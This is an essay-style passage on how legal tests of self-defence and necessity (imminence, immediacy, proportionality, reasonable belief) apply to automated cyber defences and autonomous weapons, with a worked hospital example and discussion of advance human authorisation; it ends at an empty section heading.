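# How legal standards of justified action apply when machines leave no time to deliberate

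## How the law uses time to judge emergency action

Most legal systems let people do things in an emergency that would otherwise be unlawful. If someone hits an attacker, or breaks a stranger's window to reach medicine for a dying man, a court may later have to decide whether the emergency made the act acceptable. Judges give a great deal of weight to time in that decision, asking how close the danger was, how soon the response came, and whether the person had a moment to think.

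Judges worked these questions out for people, who all need roughly the same time to notice a threat and react. But a program that guards a computer network can detect an attack, pick a response and carry it out before anyone has finished reading the alert. There are four main views about what follows from this. The first is that the old tests work for fast machines just as they do for frightened people. The second relies on pre-authorisation, in which people decide in advance that a system may act by itself under stated conditions. The third is that a person must decide at the time, and the fourth is that designers must make the machine wait until a person can.

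### The vocabulary

A justification makes normally forbidden conduct permissible. In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) gives the example of Pauline, who smashes the window of a closed pharmacy at night to get the drug that saves a man having a heart attack outside. She is fully justified, even though she owes the owner for the glass. An excuse leaves the act wrong but spares the actor blame. A man who wakes to a noise, panics and hits his own lodger may have an excuse, but hitting the lodger was still wrong.

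"Necessity" has two legal meanings. It usually refers to the requirement that no less harmful means would reasonably have averted the danger. For example, shooting an intruder was unnecessary if locking the door would have kept him out. "Necessity" is also the name of a separate defence for people who choose the lesser of two harms, which is the defence Pauline would use. Steinhoff warns against taking "least harmful means" literally, because courts do not demand it and a person under attack could hardly comply. Steinhoff also argues that the requirement exists less to protect the aggressor than to protect innocent people whom a defender might needlessly harm, a purpose that matters for any machine that sometimes picks the wrong target.

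Proportionality requires that defensive harm not be excessive for the purpose of stopping the attack. Breaking a man's arm is proportionate if he is about to stab you, but not if he is about to shove you. Countries draw the line in different places. Simons (2008) notes in *Self-Defense* that German law rules out only a grossly disproportionate response.

Two more terms, imminence and immediacy, concern time directly. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, distinguishes them in the law of self-defence between states, and the distinction works for individuals too. Imminence is how close in time the threatened attack is, so it governs how early a defender may act. A raised knife is an imminent threat, unlike a promise to buy one next month. Immediacy is how soon the response follows the attack, so it governs how late a defender may act.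 Hitting back during the fight passes this test, but hitting back days later is revenge.

Courts treat time as a limit on when a person may act, as evidence that the person had no alternative, and as a reason for leniency towards someone who had to hurry.

### Too early and too late

Older common-law wording often allowed defensive force only against "imminent" danger. Section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) instead allows a person to use force when he believes it is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The Institute adopted the Code as a template statute in 1962, and it influenced new criminal codes in thirty-four states.

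The new phrase shifts attention from the moment when the blow will land to the last moment when the defender can prevent it. These moments are often nearly the same, but they can differ. Hawaii adopted the section almost unchanged. The official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Use of force in self-protection* explains that this changed Hawaii's law, since the harm need no longer be imminent in the common-law sense. A defender may act before the attacker has loaded his gun or fetched his friends.

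New Jersey's version, *Use of force in self-protection* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2024), keeps "immediately necessary" and adds that the belief must be reasonable. Under the New Jersey Courts' jury instruction, a claim of self-defence fails if the force was not immediately necessary or was disproportionate. A man who expects a beating next week cannot attack tonight under either wording, because he has a week to call the police.

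The law also limits how late a person may act. The phrase "on the present occasion" rules out retaliation for a past assault. The American Law Institute applied the same idea to property. An owner may use force to take back stolen goods immediately or in fresh pursuit of the thief. After that, the owner may use force only against someone who has no claim of right to the property and, in the case of land, only if waiting for a court order would also be an exceptional hardship.

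The most famous statement of the limit comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, with many American recruits, occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. By the British account they arrived on 16 December, and by 29 December they had several hundred men and twelve cannon and were firing on people on the opposite shore. An American steamboat, the Caroline, carried men and arms to them. Waxman (2018) recounts in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that on the night of the 29th Canadian militia under British authority crossed to the American shore, where the boat lay. They set it on fire and sent it down the current towards the falls. At least one American died.

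Webster and Ashburton's *Diplomatic and Official Papers* contains a full record of the argument that followed. In April 1841, Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote to the British minister in Washington that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". International lawyers have quoted the line ever since. Thomas Oakley, in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), reads it as a test of necessity in which imminence is only one factor.

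Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle this and other disputes, replied in July 1842. He accepted Webster's test and argued that the raid met it, because British protests had had no effect and an American militia regiment had watched the firing from a neighbouring island without interfering. He asked how long a man must wait for help when someone is striking him down from ground he may not enter.

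Ashburton then made a narrower argument about the night itself. The raiders expected to find the Caroline at Navy Island, which was British ground. Their commander discovered that the boat was on the American side only when he rounded the point of the island, and Ashburton said this left no moment for deliberation. The argument is a little awkward for Britain, because the attack was planned and followed thirteen days of trouble, and the shortage of time that Ashburton relied on began only partway through the raid. Webster did not pursue the point. In August he accepted Ashburton's assurances, including an admission that Britain should have explained and apologised at once, and dropped the complaint. The two governments never agreed on whether the raid had met the test they both accepted.

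### What a shortage of time proves

Webster's letter also lists conditions that lawyers quote less often. Britain had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, that "daylight could not be waited for", that the raiders could not have separated the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough. The raiders might have tried any of these alternatives with more time, so the less time they had, the stronger the evidence that they had no milder option.

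Roscini generalizes this by treating imminence and immediacy as indicators that a state had no other reasonable means of protecting itself, rather than as separate requirements. On this account, once an attack is under way, a court should almost always presume that peaceful measures will not stop it. The state need not have tried those measures first if it could reasonably foresee that they would fail. If the attack has not begun, the case for force gets stronger as the attack gets closer.

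Delay can weaken a claim that force was necessary. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American measures against Nicaragua were unnecessary, partly because they came several months after the government of El Salvador had beaten back the offensive they were supposed to counter. Roscini adds that this inference must stay flexible. A state may be slow because it is far from the fighting, because it tried negotiation first, or because it could not tell who had attacked it, a common difficulty after a cyberattack.

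Domestic law uses the same reasoning on a smaller scale. Under the American Law Institute's text, an owner must ask an intruder to stop before using force to protect property. He may skip the request if he believes it would be useless or dangerous, or if substantial damage would occur before he could make it. Similarly, a person may not use deadly force when he knows he could retreat in complete safety, though someone with two seconds to act is unlikely to know that. This rule has exceptions for his home and usually his workplace.

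The inference depends on an unstated assumption that the defender reacts at human speed. A program that responds in a tenth of a second can do far more in two seconds than a night watchman can, so the watchman's lack of time is poor evidence about what the program could have done. The program may have had time for a warning, a block or a partial shutdown.

### Allowance for people in a hurry

The third use of time is more lenient. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. United States* (1921) had shot and killed a man named Hermis at a work site in Texas. Holmes's opinion for the Court described evidence that Hermis had attacked Brown with a knife twice before and had sent word that next time one of them would leave in a black box. On the day of the killing, Hermis came at him with a knife again. Brown backed away about 25 feet to the coat where he kept a pistol and fired four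 shots as Hermis struck at him, according to Quimbee's case summary. The trial judge told the jury that a man under attack must retreat if he safely can, and the jury convicted Brown of second-degree murder.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Holmes wrote that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." The law did not require Brown to stop and consider whether a reasonable man might have thought it possible to flee, or to disable Hermis instead of killing him. Brown had a few seconds, since he had covered 25 feet, but Holmes was concerned with what a court can fairly ask of a person in that time.

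The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from Jamaica, reached a similar position in Palmer v R (1971). Palmer and others had made off with some cannabis, the people they took it from chased them, and one of the pursuers died of a gunshot wound. Palmer lost his appeal, but Lord Morris's explanation of self-defence became the standard one in English law. A person under attack cannot "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs. If in a "moment of unexpected anguish" he did only what he honestly and instinctively thought necessary, that is "most potent evidence" that his action was reasonable. Lord Morris thus made an allowance for instinct and also treated it as a decent guide to what the situation required.

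Graham v. Connor (1989) extended the allowance to the American police. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries in the encounter, and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and must allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often make in tense and uncertain conditions. In Barnes v. Felix (2025) the Court added that judges may not consider only the moment of the threat.

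All three judgments rest on the facts that fear narrows people's attention, that careful thought is slow, and that a jury in a quiet room can easily forget both. It is unclear how much of this applies to a program, which feels no fear, or to its designers, who may have had months to think.

### Reasonable belief and honest mistakes

People in a hurry get things wrong, so the law needs a rule for mistakes. Courts in American states generally ask what the defender believed and whether the belief was reasonable. In State v. Kelly (1984), New Jersey's highest court quoted the U.S. Supreme Court on the uplifted knife and said that the defender's judgement must be reasonable but need not be correct.

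Simons breaks the American test for self-defense into six beliefs. The defender must believe that someone was threatening him, that the threatened harm was of a certain gravity, that force would prevent it, that his own force would be of similar gravity, that the harm would come at once if he did nothing, and that nothing gentler would work. A court asks whether he held each belief and whether a reasonable person would have held it.

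Suppose an actor in costume walks into a shop waving a convincing toy gun, and the shopkeeper knocks him down. If the shopkeeper honestly and reasonably believed he had to defend himself, he has a full defense in most American states. Lawyers disagree about whether that defense is an excuse or a justification. Some say he is only excused, because he hurt someone who was threatening nobody. Others say he is justified, because he did what anyone with his information ought to have done. Simons takes the second view, arguing that standards of reasonableness guide people before they act. Under the American Law Institute's text, at least, a justification in criminal law leaves any civil claim intact, so the shopkeeper might still owe the actor damages even if he was justified.

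Legal systems treat an honest but unreasonable mistake differently. In England an honest belief is enough for a full defence, however odd it is. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the defender's actual belief protects him from conviction for a crime that requires purpose, such as intentional killing, but prosecutors can charge him with a crime of recklessness or negligence if he was reckless or negligent in forming that belief.

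Simons mainly objects that people under sudden attack may have no beliefs on most of the six points. In Valentine v. Commonwealth, a Virginia case from 1948, a woman was cutting flowers in her garden when a larger and stronger woman struck her from behind. She hit back with closed fists, forgetting that one of them held an open knife, and the attacker died. The court dismissed the prosecution, though she could hardly have formed a belief about how much harm she was about to do. Simons would still require that a defender believe violence was imminent and act in order to stop it. Beyond that, a court would ask only whether the defender showed reasonable self-control.

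A program, by contrast, can record an estimate for each of the six points in a few milliseconds, and it has no temper to control.

### How little time there is

Deliberation time is the time between noticing a danger and the last moment when action can still avert it. The human review window is the time a person has to approve or stop a machine's proposed action. This window cannot be longer than the deliberation time and is usually shorter, because the machine needs part of that time to detect the threat and carry out the response.

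The military figures below come from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which argues for a minimum delay before most lethal engagements. The nuclear figure is the flight time of an intercontinental missile, and detection and confirmation use up some of it. The cyber defence figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate because networks and attacks vary widely.

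| System | Time available | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Active protection on armoured vehicles, such as Trophy and Iron Fist | Milliseconds | A grenade or anti-tank missile already in flight |
| Interception of rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds | Seconds from radar detection | A projectile already in flight |
| Patriot air defence | Under ten seconds in one 2003 engagement, which brought down a British aircraft | The apparent approach of a missile |
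| Nuclear warning | Under 30 minutes | The flight of an intercontinental missile |
| Automated cyber defence | Milliseconds to seconds | The speed of the malicious code |

Some of these shortages are inherent, meaning that the danger itself sets them. An army cannot slow down a mortar round by reorganising. Others are induced by the way people organise or speed up the work, as when a headquarters asks its analysts to approve more targets in an hour than they can examine. Real systems can combine the two kinds that the table separates. A missile's flight time is inherent, but a slow radar or a confusing screen can waste half of it.

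### The hospital case

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to defend its computer network. The system detects malware that will encrypt the patient records in 2 seconds. To stop it, the system can either disable the server that is sending the malware, which takes 50 milliseconds, or cut the hospital's own network, which takes 100 milliseconds and halts non-urgent care for an hour. A person needs at least 5 seconds to assess the alarm and decide. The hospital gets 400 such alarms a year, and in 1 out of 200 the server that the system identifies belongs to an innocent party.

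The deliberation time is 1.95 seconds for disabling the server and 1.9 seconds for cutting the network. A person would act at least 3 seconds too late to do either. If the system always disables the server, it will harm about two innocent parties a year. If it always cuts the network, the hospital will lose 400 hours of non-urgent care. If it always waits for a person, the malware will encrypt the records every time.

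The two responses also differ in law. The hospital may switch off its own network, though it has duties to patients whose care the shutdown delays. Striking back at someone else's computer is generally illegal unless a defence applies. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain make it a crime to damage or impair another person's computer without authority, and neither has a general exception for victims of an attack.

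Ordinary self-defence fits this case awkwardly, because section 3.04 of the *Model Penal Code* covers force against a person, not a server. The Code's section on the choice of evils, the American name for the lesser-harm defence, is a closer match. The hospital would have to believe that disabling the server was necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm would have to be greater than the one the computer-crime statute aims to prevent. The defence also fails if the legislature has already dealt with the situation or plainly meant to exclude the claim. It might not be available in federal court at all. In 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal judges may recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides.

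Even where the defence exists, a prosecutor could easily point out that the hospital had a second way to save the records and nearly two seconds to use it, and that the burden would have fallen on the hospital and its own patients.

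## The view that speed leaves the old tests intact

On the first view, the law doesn't need to change for fast machines. A court looks at how much time there was because a shortage of time is good evidence that the defender had no milder option. If malware will do its damage in two seconds, its victim has no time to call the server's owner or go to a judge, and so can prove necessity more easily than someone who watched a burglar work all night. If there was time for a milder response, the claim fails, as it always has. The same reasoning applies whether a person or a program responded.

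The view depends on the claim that imminence matters only as a stand-in for necessity, an idea criminal lawyers were arguing about long before anyone worried about AI.

### Imminence as a stand-in for necessity

Paul Robinson, an American scholar of criminal law, made the case in a 1984 treatise with the example of a kidnapper who locks a man up and announces that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, which gives the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. Under a strict imminence rule, the prisoner must wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife, when it will probably be too late. Robinson's own rule, which Christopher quotes in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, lets a victim act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively".

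Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, invents more cases of this kind. Carl is repairing the outside of a space station when Denise, who has sworn to kill him, moves to unhook his tether. His suit holds two days of air, so his death is not imminent, but he can prevent it only by shooting Denise now. Albert sits in a locked cell with a pistol and one bullet while Bertha leaves to fetch a crowd of attackers. Allhoff thinks Carl and Albert may both shoot, and that the law should drop imminence as a separate requirement.

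Allhoff admits that the law reports contain no real cases like these, and so also argues from decided cases. When American judges reject a self-defense claim because the danger was not imminent, they could usually have rejected it because the force was unnecessary. In Ha v. State, an Alaska case from 1995, a man had beaten a fisherman named Ha and threatened to kill him. Ha sat up all night with a rifle, went looking for the man in the morning and shot him in the back. The court said that inevitable harm is not the same as imminent harm. It could just as well have said that the force was unnecessary because Ha should have tried the police.

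State v. Norman (1989) is a harder case. Judy Norman's husband had abused her for about twenty years. He burned her, forced her into prostitution at a truck stop, made her sleep on the floor and threatened to kill her. The police came, but she was too afraid of him to file a complaint. That night, while he slept, she took her grandchild to a neighbour's house, came back with a pistol and shot him in the head. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider self-defence. The North Carolina Supreme Court agreed, because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat and because she had had "ample time and opportunity" to find other help.

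The remark about other help is really about necessity, and it is the weaker part of the judgment. Ferzan supports the imminence rule in *Defending Imminence* (2004), but she cites considerable evidence against the court's optimism. Women with violent partners are in most danger when they leave, some have no shelter to go to, and police have sometimes advised them not to complain. Allhoff is unsure whether Norman should have lost. A jury that considered only necessity might still have convicted her, since she had already got out of the house once that night. But it would have had to consider how good her alternatives were, and the imminence rule kept any jury from doing so.

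Christopher objects that an imminence rule favours whoever has the faster weapon. Suppose two men, A and B, distrust each other and are walking across a field. A has a slow old gun, so he draws first, at time 0, and will fire at time 5. B draws at 1 and fires at 4, and B counts as the defender. Now suppose A has a quick new gun and can wait. B again draws at 1 and will fire at 4, but A draws at 2 and fires at 3. B now counts as the aggressor, although he has done exactly what he did before.

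Robinson's rule handles differences in speed better. It lets a defender act at the last moment that still allows an effective defence, so slow defenders may start early, but fast ones must wait. In the hospital case, a person who needs 5 seconds would have to start about 3 seconds before the alarm, with no evidence. The program can wait 1.95 seconds after the alarm and use that time to check. Anyone who wants force to be used late and on good evidence has some reason to welcome a fast defender.

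### Attacks between states

International lawyers also disagree about how imminence and immediacy relate to necessity. Roscini treats them as indicators of necessity, and notes that Tom Ruys counts them as components of it and Yoram Dinstein as separate requirements. If they are only indicators, a faster attack changes the evidence but not the test. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the UN Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and Roscini has no doubt that they cover AI.

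On this account, the justification for force depends on whether the state had alternatives. Roscini adopts Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer's (2013) presumption that peaceful means will not stop an attack already under way, and James Green's (2006) rule that a state may skip futile options. For a cyberattack, the options include negotiation, sanctions, police work and cyber defences short of force. A program can try a cyber defence before diplomats can make contact, so a fast defender may have more alternatives to rule out than a slow one.

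The old rules also include requirements that a fast system could easily skip. Roscini says that before using force, a victim state should normally call on the attacker to stop, unless this would be futile. A machine authorized to use force would have to send that demand itself or leave a person enough time to send it. Someone must also be able to halt the response if the UN Security Council takes effective measures.

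In a 2020 article on autonomous cyber capabilities, which Roscini cites, Peter Margulies argues that some attacks move so fast that only software can respond in time, and that banning such software would give an advantage to states that break the law. He also thinks the software is poor at judging context and could easily get proportionality wrong, so states that use it should take every feasible precaution. On this view, the old tests still apply, but states have to do more beforehand to meet them.

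Most hostile cyber operations fall short of an armed attack, which would entitle the injured state to use force. A state may respond to lesser wrongs with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally breach its obligations to the wrongdoer but are allowed as a way to make the wrongdoer comply with the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in 2001. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. The injured state must first call on the other state to stop, give notice of its countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 makes an exception for "urgent countermeasures" that are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a wrongdoer that would use the warning to withdraw its money from foreign banks.

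International law already has a modest rule for states with no time. It drops the requirements to give notice and offer to negotiate but keeps everything else, including, on its wording, the demand to stop. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, went further in 2018 and denied that a state must always give notice before it answers a covert cyber intrusion. Even on his reading, only states may take countermeasures, so a private hospital could not use the rule. States may also take them only against a state that is responsible for the wrong, and identifying that state can take much longer than finding the server.

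### What imminence might do by itself

Some lawyers accept that the imminence requirement is meant to ensure that force is necessary, but still want to keep it as a firm rule. Joshua Dressler argues, according to Christopher, that people are bad at predicting violence, and that the risk of factual error almost disappears once an attack is under way or about to start. Christopher answers that a man with a gun at his head may be facing a toy, an unloaded pistol or an attacker about to lose his nerve. In each case force is unnecessary, even though the threat could not look more imminent.

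Steinhoff (2015) has a good reply to this in *Self-Defense and Imminence*. A cowboy sees in a mirror that a hired killer is creeping up behind him, spins round and shoots the killer. It later turns out that the killer had a rare condition and would have fled if anyone had said "Boo". Hardly anyone would conclude that the cowboy acted wrongly, because necessity depends on what a reasonable person in his position would have thought necessary. Dressler is right, then, that closeness in time usually improves the evidence, but it does not always do so. All 400 of the hospital's alarms concern attacks seconds away, yet two of them point to an innocent party's server.

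Ferzan argues that self-defence is a right to respond to aggression and that imminence marks the point at which there is aggression to respond to, so it is not a stand-in for anything else. Ferzan compares it to the actus reus of a crime, the outward act that the law requires before punishing a bad intention, and uses an example from Larry Alexander to show why this matters. B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous, always armed and a quicker shot than B. B is sure that she will confess one day and that A will then kill him. If only necessity counts, B may shoot A now, although A has done nothing and does not yet want to kill him.

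Allhoff first replies that B could move away or go to the police. If the example rules out those options, he accepts that B may shoot. Few people will agree, since A's only connection with the danger so far is a prediction of what he will do. Christopher suggests that the outward act may matter only as evidence of intention, as some writers say about attempted crimes. That does not help with this example, because A has no hostile intention for any act to reveal.

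Steinhoff gives imminence a narrower role in determining how harshly a defender may treat the other person. Someone facing an imminent attack may use the mildest of the means that promise a safe, instant and conclusive defence, and he need not run extra risks to spare his attacker. If a gun makes his survival practically certain and a taser gives him a 99 per cent chance, he may use the gun. If the law required the taser and the same man attacked him every day, his chance of surviving a hundred attacks would be about 37 per cent, while the attacker would suffer some unpleasant shocks. Steinhoff thinks it unfair to make an innocent person bear that risk for a guilty person's benefit.

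Steinhoff considers such harshness misplaced when nobody is attacking or about to attack. Early force may still be lawful under a separate justification, borrowed from German law, that Steinhoff calls "justifying defensive emergency". This justification limits the defender more tightly, and a person who faces severe force used under it may fight back.

Steinhoff requires the attack to be imminent but allows the harm to come later, which weakens some of the examples against imminence. Carl may shoot Denise because she is reaching for the tether now, and Robinson's prisoner could argue that locking him up was already an attack. Norman would find it harder to meet the requirement, and B could not meet it at all. Steinhoff's account seems the most convincing of these because it can allow early force without giving the early defender every advantage. It matters a great deal for a threat that a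 machine has predicted and nobody has yet carried out, but it changes little for defences against fast attacks, which are imminent on anyone's definition.

### When machines lengthen the warning

AI can also give people more time. A pre-emptive strike depends on anticipating a threat, and Downey (2023) points out in *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence* that prediction is basic to how AI works. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, head of the American military's Northern Command, described experiments that used AI to look days ahead.

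Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), want the law to let a machine judge in advance whether force will be necessary. Under current law, a state that foresees in 2021 an attack in 2029 cannot call force a last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. Under their proposal, a machine would apply the necessity test as of 2029, working through the moves open to each side as a chess engine does. If it found that force would be the only option left by then, and that acting sooner would do less harm, the state could use force in 2021.

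Grimal and Pollard's test has three phases. The machine verifies that the future threat is grave and credible, applies the relocated necessity test, and then checks that the target is military and that harm to civilians would not be excessive. It must also consider the aftermath, such as whether the other country could rebuild. Many of the actions they have in mind are indirect, such as propaganda that turns a population against a hostile government. They call their conclusion controversial and grant that doubts about perfect prediction are reasonable given present technology.

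Roscini objects that the proposal mistakes probability for certainty. Unlike chess, international politics has more than two players and no fixed set of legal moves. Armed attacks since 1945 have also been few, and so varied that a system has little to learn from. Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate system can give mostly false warnings. If it watched 1,000 tense situations, only one of which would end in an attack, and judged each correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would probably catch the real attack but also flag about ten of the others. A government that struck at every warning would hit about ten states that were not going to attack for each one that was. Roscini adds that a 90 per cent probability alone would arguably not be enough to act on, and that the system would at least have to show what its estimate was based on.

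A state that could forecast an attack perfectly would still have to consider alternatives to force. Roscini quotes an earlier book by Chris O'Meara, who observes that the longer the wait before an expected attack, the more pressure the threatened state is under to settle the matter peacefully. In *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, O'Meara (2022) examines states that stretch "imminent" to cover the nature of a threat as well as its timing, and concludes that they are really talking about necessity. Even on their approach, force must be the only reasonable means of stopping an attack that the state has positively identified, so a latent threat does not qualify, however grave it is.

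Grimal and Pollard could answer that their machine's forecast already covers the peaceful options and shows them failing. To do that, the machine would have to predict what diplomats who have not yet taken up their posts will say to each other in 2028. A government that believed the forecast might also not bother to negotiate.

People who hold the first view cannot dismiss predictive force so easily, because their own argument leads towards it. Allhoff imagines a terrorist training camp that will disband tomorrow. Its trainees will hide for years and then kill, and tonight is the only chance to stop them. Allhoff would allow a strike on the camp. This position is close to the legal test called the "last window of opportunity", under which a state may use force at its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is some way off. Kevin Jon Heller argued on the blog Opinio Juris in June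 2025 that the test is not the law and should not be.

Robinson's prisoner relies on the same logic as the general who wants to bomb the camp, so a supporter of the first view has to explain why the prisoner deserves more trust. The best explanation is that the prisoner has better evidence. The kidnapper has announced his plan and locked the door, and the prisoner can see that he has nobody to call. A government with years of warning and a computer's probability estimate rarely has evidence that strong. Allhoff gets a clear answer in the camp example only by stipulating that diplomacy, the police and a change of heart will all fail.

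### The verdict on the hospital case

Two seconds was too little time for anyone to telephone the server's owner, call the police or apply for a court order, so the hospital's failure to try these things is not evidence against it. Whether the hospital should have let itself depend on a two-second response is a separate question.

The program could have cut the hospital's own network instead of disabling the server, so the deadline does not show that disabling the server was necessary. Roscini includes passive cyber defences among the alternatives to force between states, and disconnecting a network is a highly passive defence. If the same reasoning applies to a hospital, its claim of necessity is doubtful.

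The hospital's best reply is that disconnecting is a form of retreat. Allhoff shows that American law often lets people stand their ground even when they could safely leave, and that nearly every state lets them do so at home. Steinhoff's taser argument also supports the hospital. One lost hour of non-urgent care is a small loss, but a year of alarms would add up to nearly 17 lost days, and it seems unfair that the hospital should keep bearing the losses from other people's crimes. Roscini notes that under international law, a victim state may measure its response against a series of attacks taken together.

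These arguments justify harm to attackers well but harm to bystanders badly. Steinhoff says that the harsh version of necessity covers harm to aggressors, and that harm to bystanders needs another justification, such as the choice of the lesser harm. A man who stands his ground at home usually knows whom he is fighting, but the program does not identify which of its alarms point to an innocent party's server.

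On the first view, the program should cut the hospital's network when this interrupts only an hour of non-urgent care. The hospital has a credible claim of necessity for disabling the server only if disconnecting would fail or would endanger patients. A court could reach that result under existing law, months later and with the logs available, but the program would have 1.9 seconds to work out which situation it was in.

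## The view that the judgement can be made in advance

On the second view, the hospital should decide long before any alarm what its program will do. Managers, lawyers and engineers can spend months arguing over whether to disable the server or cut the network, and then write their decision into the program. When the malware arrives, the program carries out that decision. A court should therefore ask mainly whether those people chose well, given what they knew, and focus less on the two seconds in which the program acted.

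The idea is older than computers. A general who tells sentries when they may fire authorises force in advance, and so does a landowner who sets a spring gun, though courts have mostly ruled against such landowners.

### From programming to firing

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, applies the view to weapons that detect and engage targets too fast for anyone to correct them. Armed forces already use many such weapons, including the Phalanx gun on American ships and Israel's Iron Dome. Kleczkowska divides their use into three phases and looks for human control in each.

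During development, people set the goals, choose the kinds of target and decide when the weapon may fire. They give it a library of target descriptions, and it can fire only when its sensors find a match. Kleczkowska dislikes the common claim that these weapons "select" their targets, since they only detect what people have already chosen. The designers must then test the weapon in realistic surroundings, so that its operators learn how it behaves when conditions change.

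In the deployment phase, an operator decides whether to switch the weapon on. This is a heavy responsibility because nobody can intervene afterwards. The operator must know the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what might happen, even if nobody could predict exactly what will. For example, a gun that is safe on the open sea may be dangerous near a civilian airport.

In the operational phase, the weapon detects targets and fires. Kleczkowska thinks this phase has little bearing on legality, because the weapon's actions follow from choices that people made earlier. Someone watching a screen could hardly correct a bad decision made a year earlier. She adds that human control does not prevent deliberate crimes, malfunctions or unavoidable harm to civilians, all of which happen with ordinary weapons too.

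Kleczkowska acknowledges that necessity and proportionality depend on conditions at the time of the attack, and that designers cannot foresee all of them. She concludes that a weapon can reliably pass these tests only in the limited range of situations its designers provided for. Much therefore depends on which situations they choose.

An incoming missile is a good example for this view. Kleczkowska follows Yoram Dinstein in holding that an armed attack begins when someone presses the button, so a state that shoots the missile down in flight is defending itself against an attack already under way. Sensors can measure the missile's speed and course, and diplomacy cannot stop it. She calls the legality of missile interceptors indisputable. That seems right for the type of weapon, but not for every use of it. In 2003 a Patriot battery, also an interceptor, brought down a British aircraft, and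 the way its operators had set it up is open to dispute.

Kleczkowska rejects autonomous first strikes. Governments disagree about what counts as an imminent attack, so a programmer would have to settle that question for the weapon. The programmer would also have to decide what evidence points to a coming attack and how the weapon could tell that force was the last resort. Future attacks can take far more forms than anyone can list, and the weapon might start a war that nobody in government had decided to fight. Kleczkowska would still treat the strike as the state's own act, unless perhaps a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the weapon's data had caused it. She expects states to let machines assess threats but to leave the order for a first strike to a person. Grimal and Pollard's forecasting machine would need a list of future circumstances, which Kleczkowska thinks nobody can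 write.

### Advance control directives

If the important decision comes early, someone has to make it properly. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a procedure borrowed from medicine. In an advance care directive, a patient decides which treatments doctors may give once she can no longer speak for herself. These directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted a way to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. In Devitt's military version, the advance control directive, a commander decides what a system may do while nobody can intervene.

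Devitt bases the procedure on eight functions of command described by the historian Martin van Creveld. People perform each function in advance, and the system performs its part later.

| Function | What people do beforehand | What the system does later |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | Study their own forces, the enemy, and the likely weather and terrain | Reads its sensors and notes what has changed |
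| Handling information | Build a digital copy of the battlefield | Processes data on board |
| Assessing the situation | Work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts | Compares the situation with those scenarios |
| Analysing objectives | Compare ways of reaching each objective | Uses the approved means that suits the latest data |
| Deciding | Set the options and the conditions that trigger them | Picks an option that the directive allows |
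| Planning | Fix the order of actions | Follows that order |
| Giving orders | Write the directive and check that the system interprets it correctly | Acts within its limits |
| Monitoring | Adjust the limits after simulated runs | Keeps a record and reports when contact resumes |

The best part of the proposal is that a simulation can run at any speed. A team can slow down a two-second cyber attack and spend an afternoon examining each decision the defence program makes, or speed up an undersea patrol in which nothing happens for days.

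The resulting document describes the machine, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It also records the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, how to recover a damaged machine, and what data to keep for a later review. Devitt wants it to cover inaction as well. If an unmanned vessel on a secret patrol passes a stranded boat, its commander should already have decided whether it will reveal itself and help.

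Devitt argues that a signature makes a commander responsible only if the commander has been properly informed, just as a patient's consent counts only if her doctor has properly informed her. An officer who has seen only the facts that suit someone else's agenda has not really made the decision. Australia already has a system of control for autonomous weapons that runs from legal and policy foundations through testing to the decision to use the weapon. Devitt wants commanders to take part well before they sign anything, while engineers are still developing the technology.

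Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they often do not change the outcomes that matter. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and few people can discuss every possibility in enough depth beforehand. Devitt replies that machines are easier to plan for, because a machine will not change its mind and its owners can restrict it to a few functions. This is only a partial answer, because the patients' main difficulty was foreseeing the situation, and a war is surely no easier to foresee than an illness.

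The comparison with medicine also fails on consent, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of people who have never heard of the directive. Devitt points out that commanders risk moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. That risk gives them a reason to take care, but it doesn't give bystanders any say in the decision.

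### Rules that a program checks before acting

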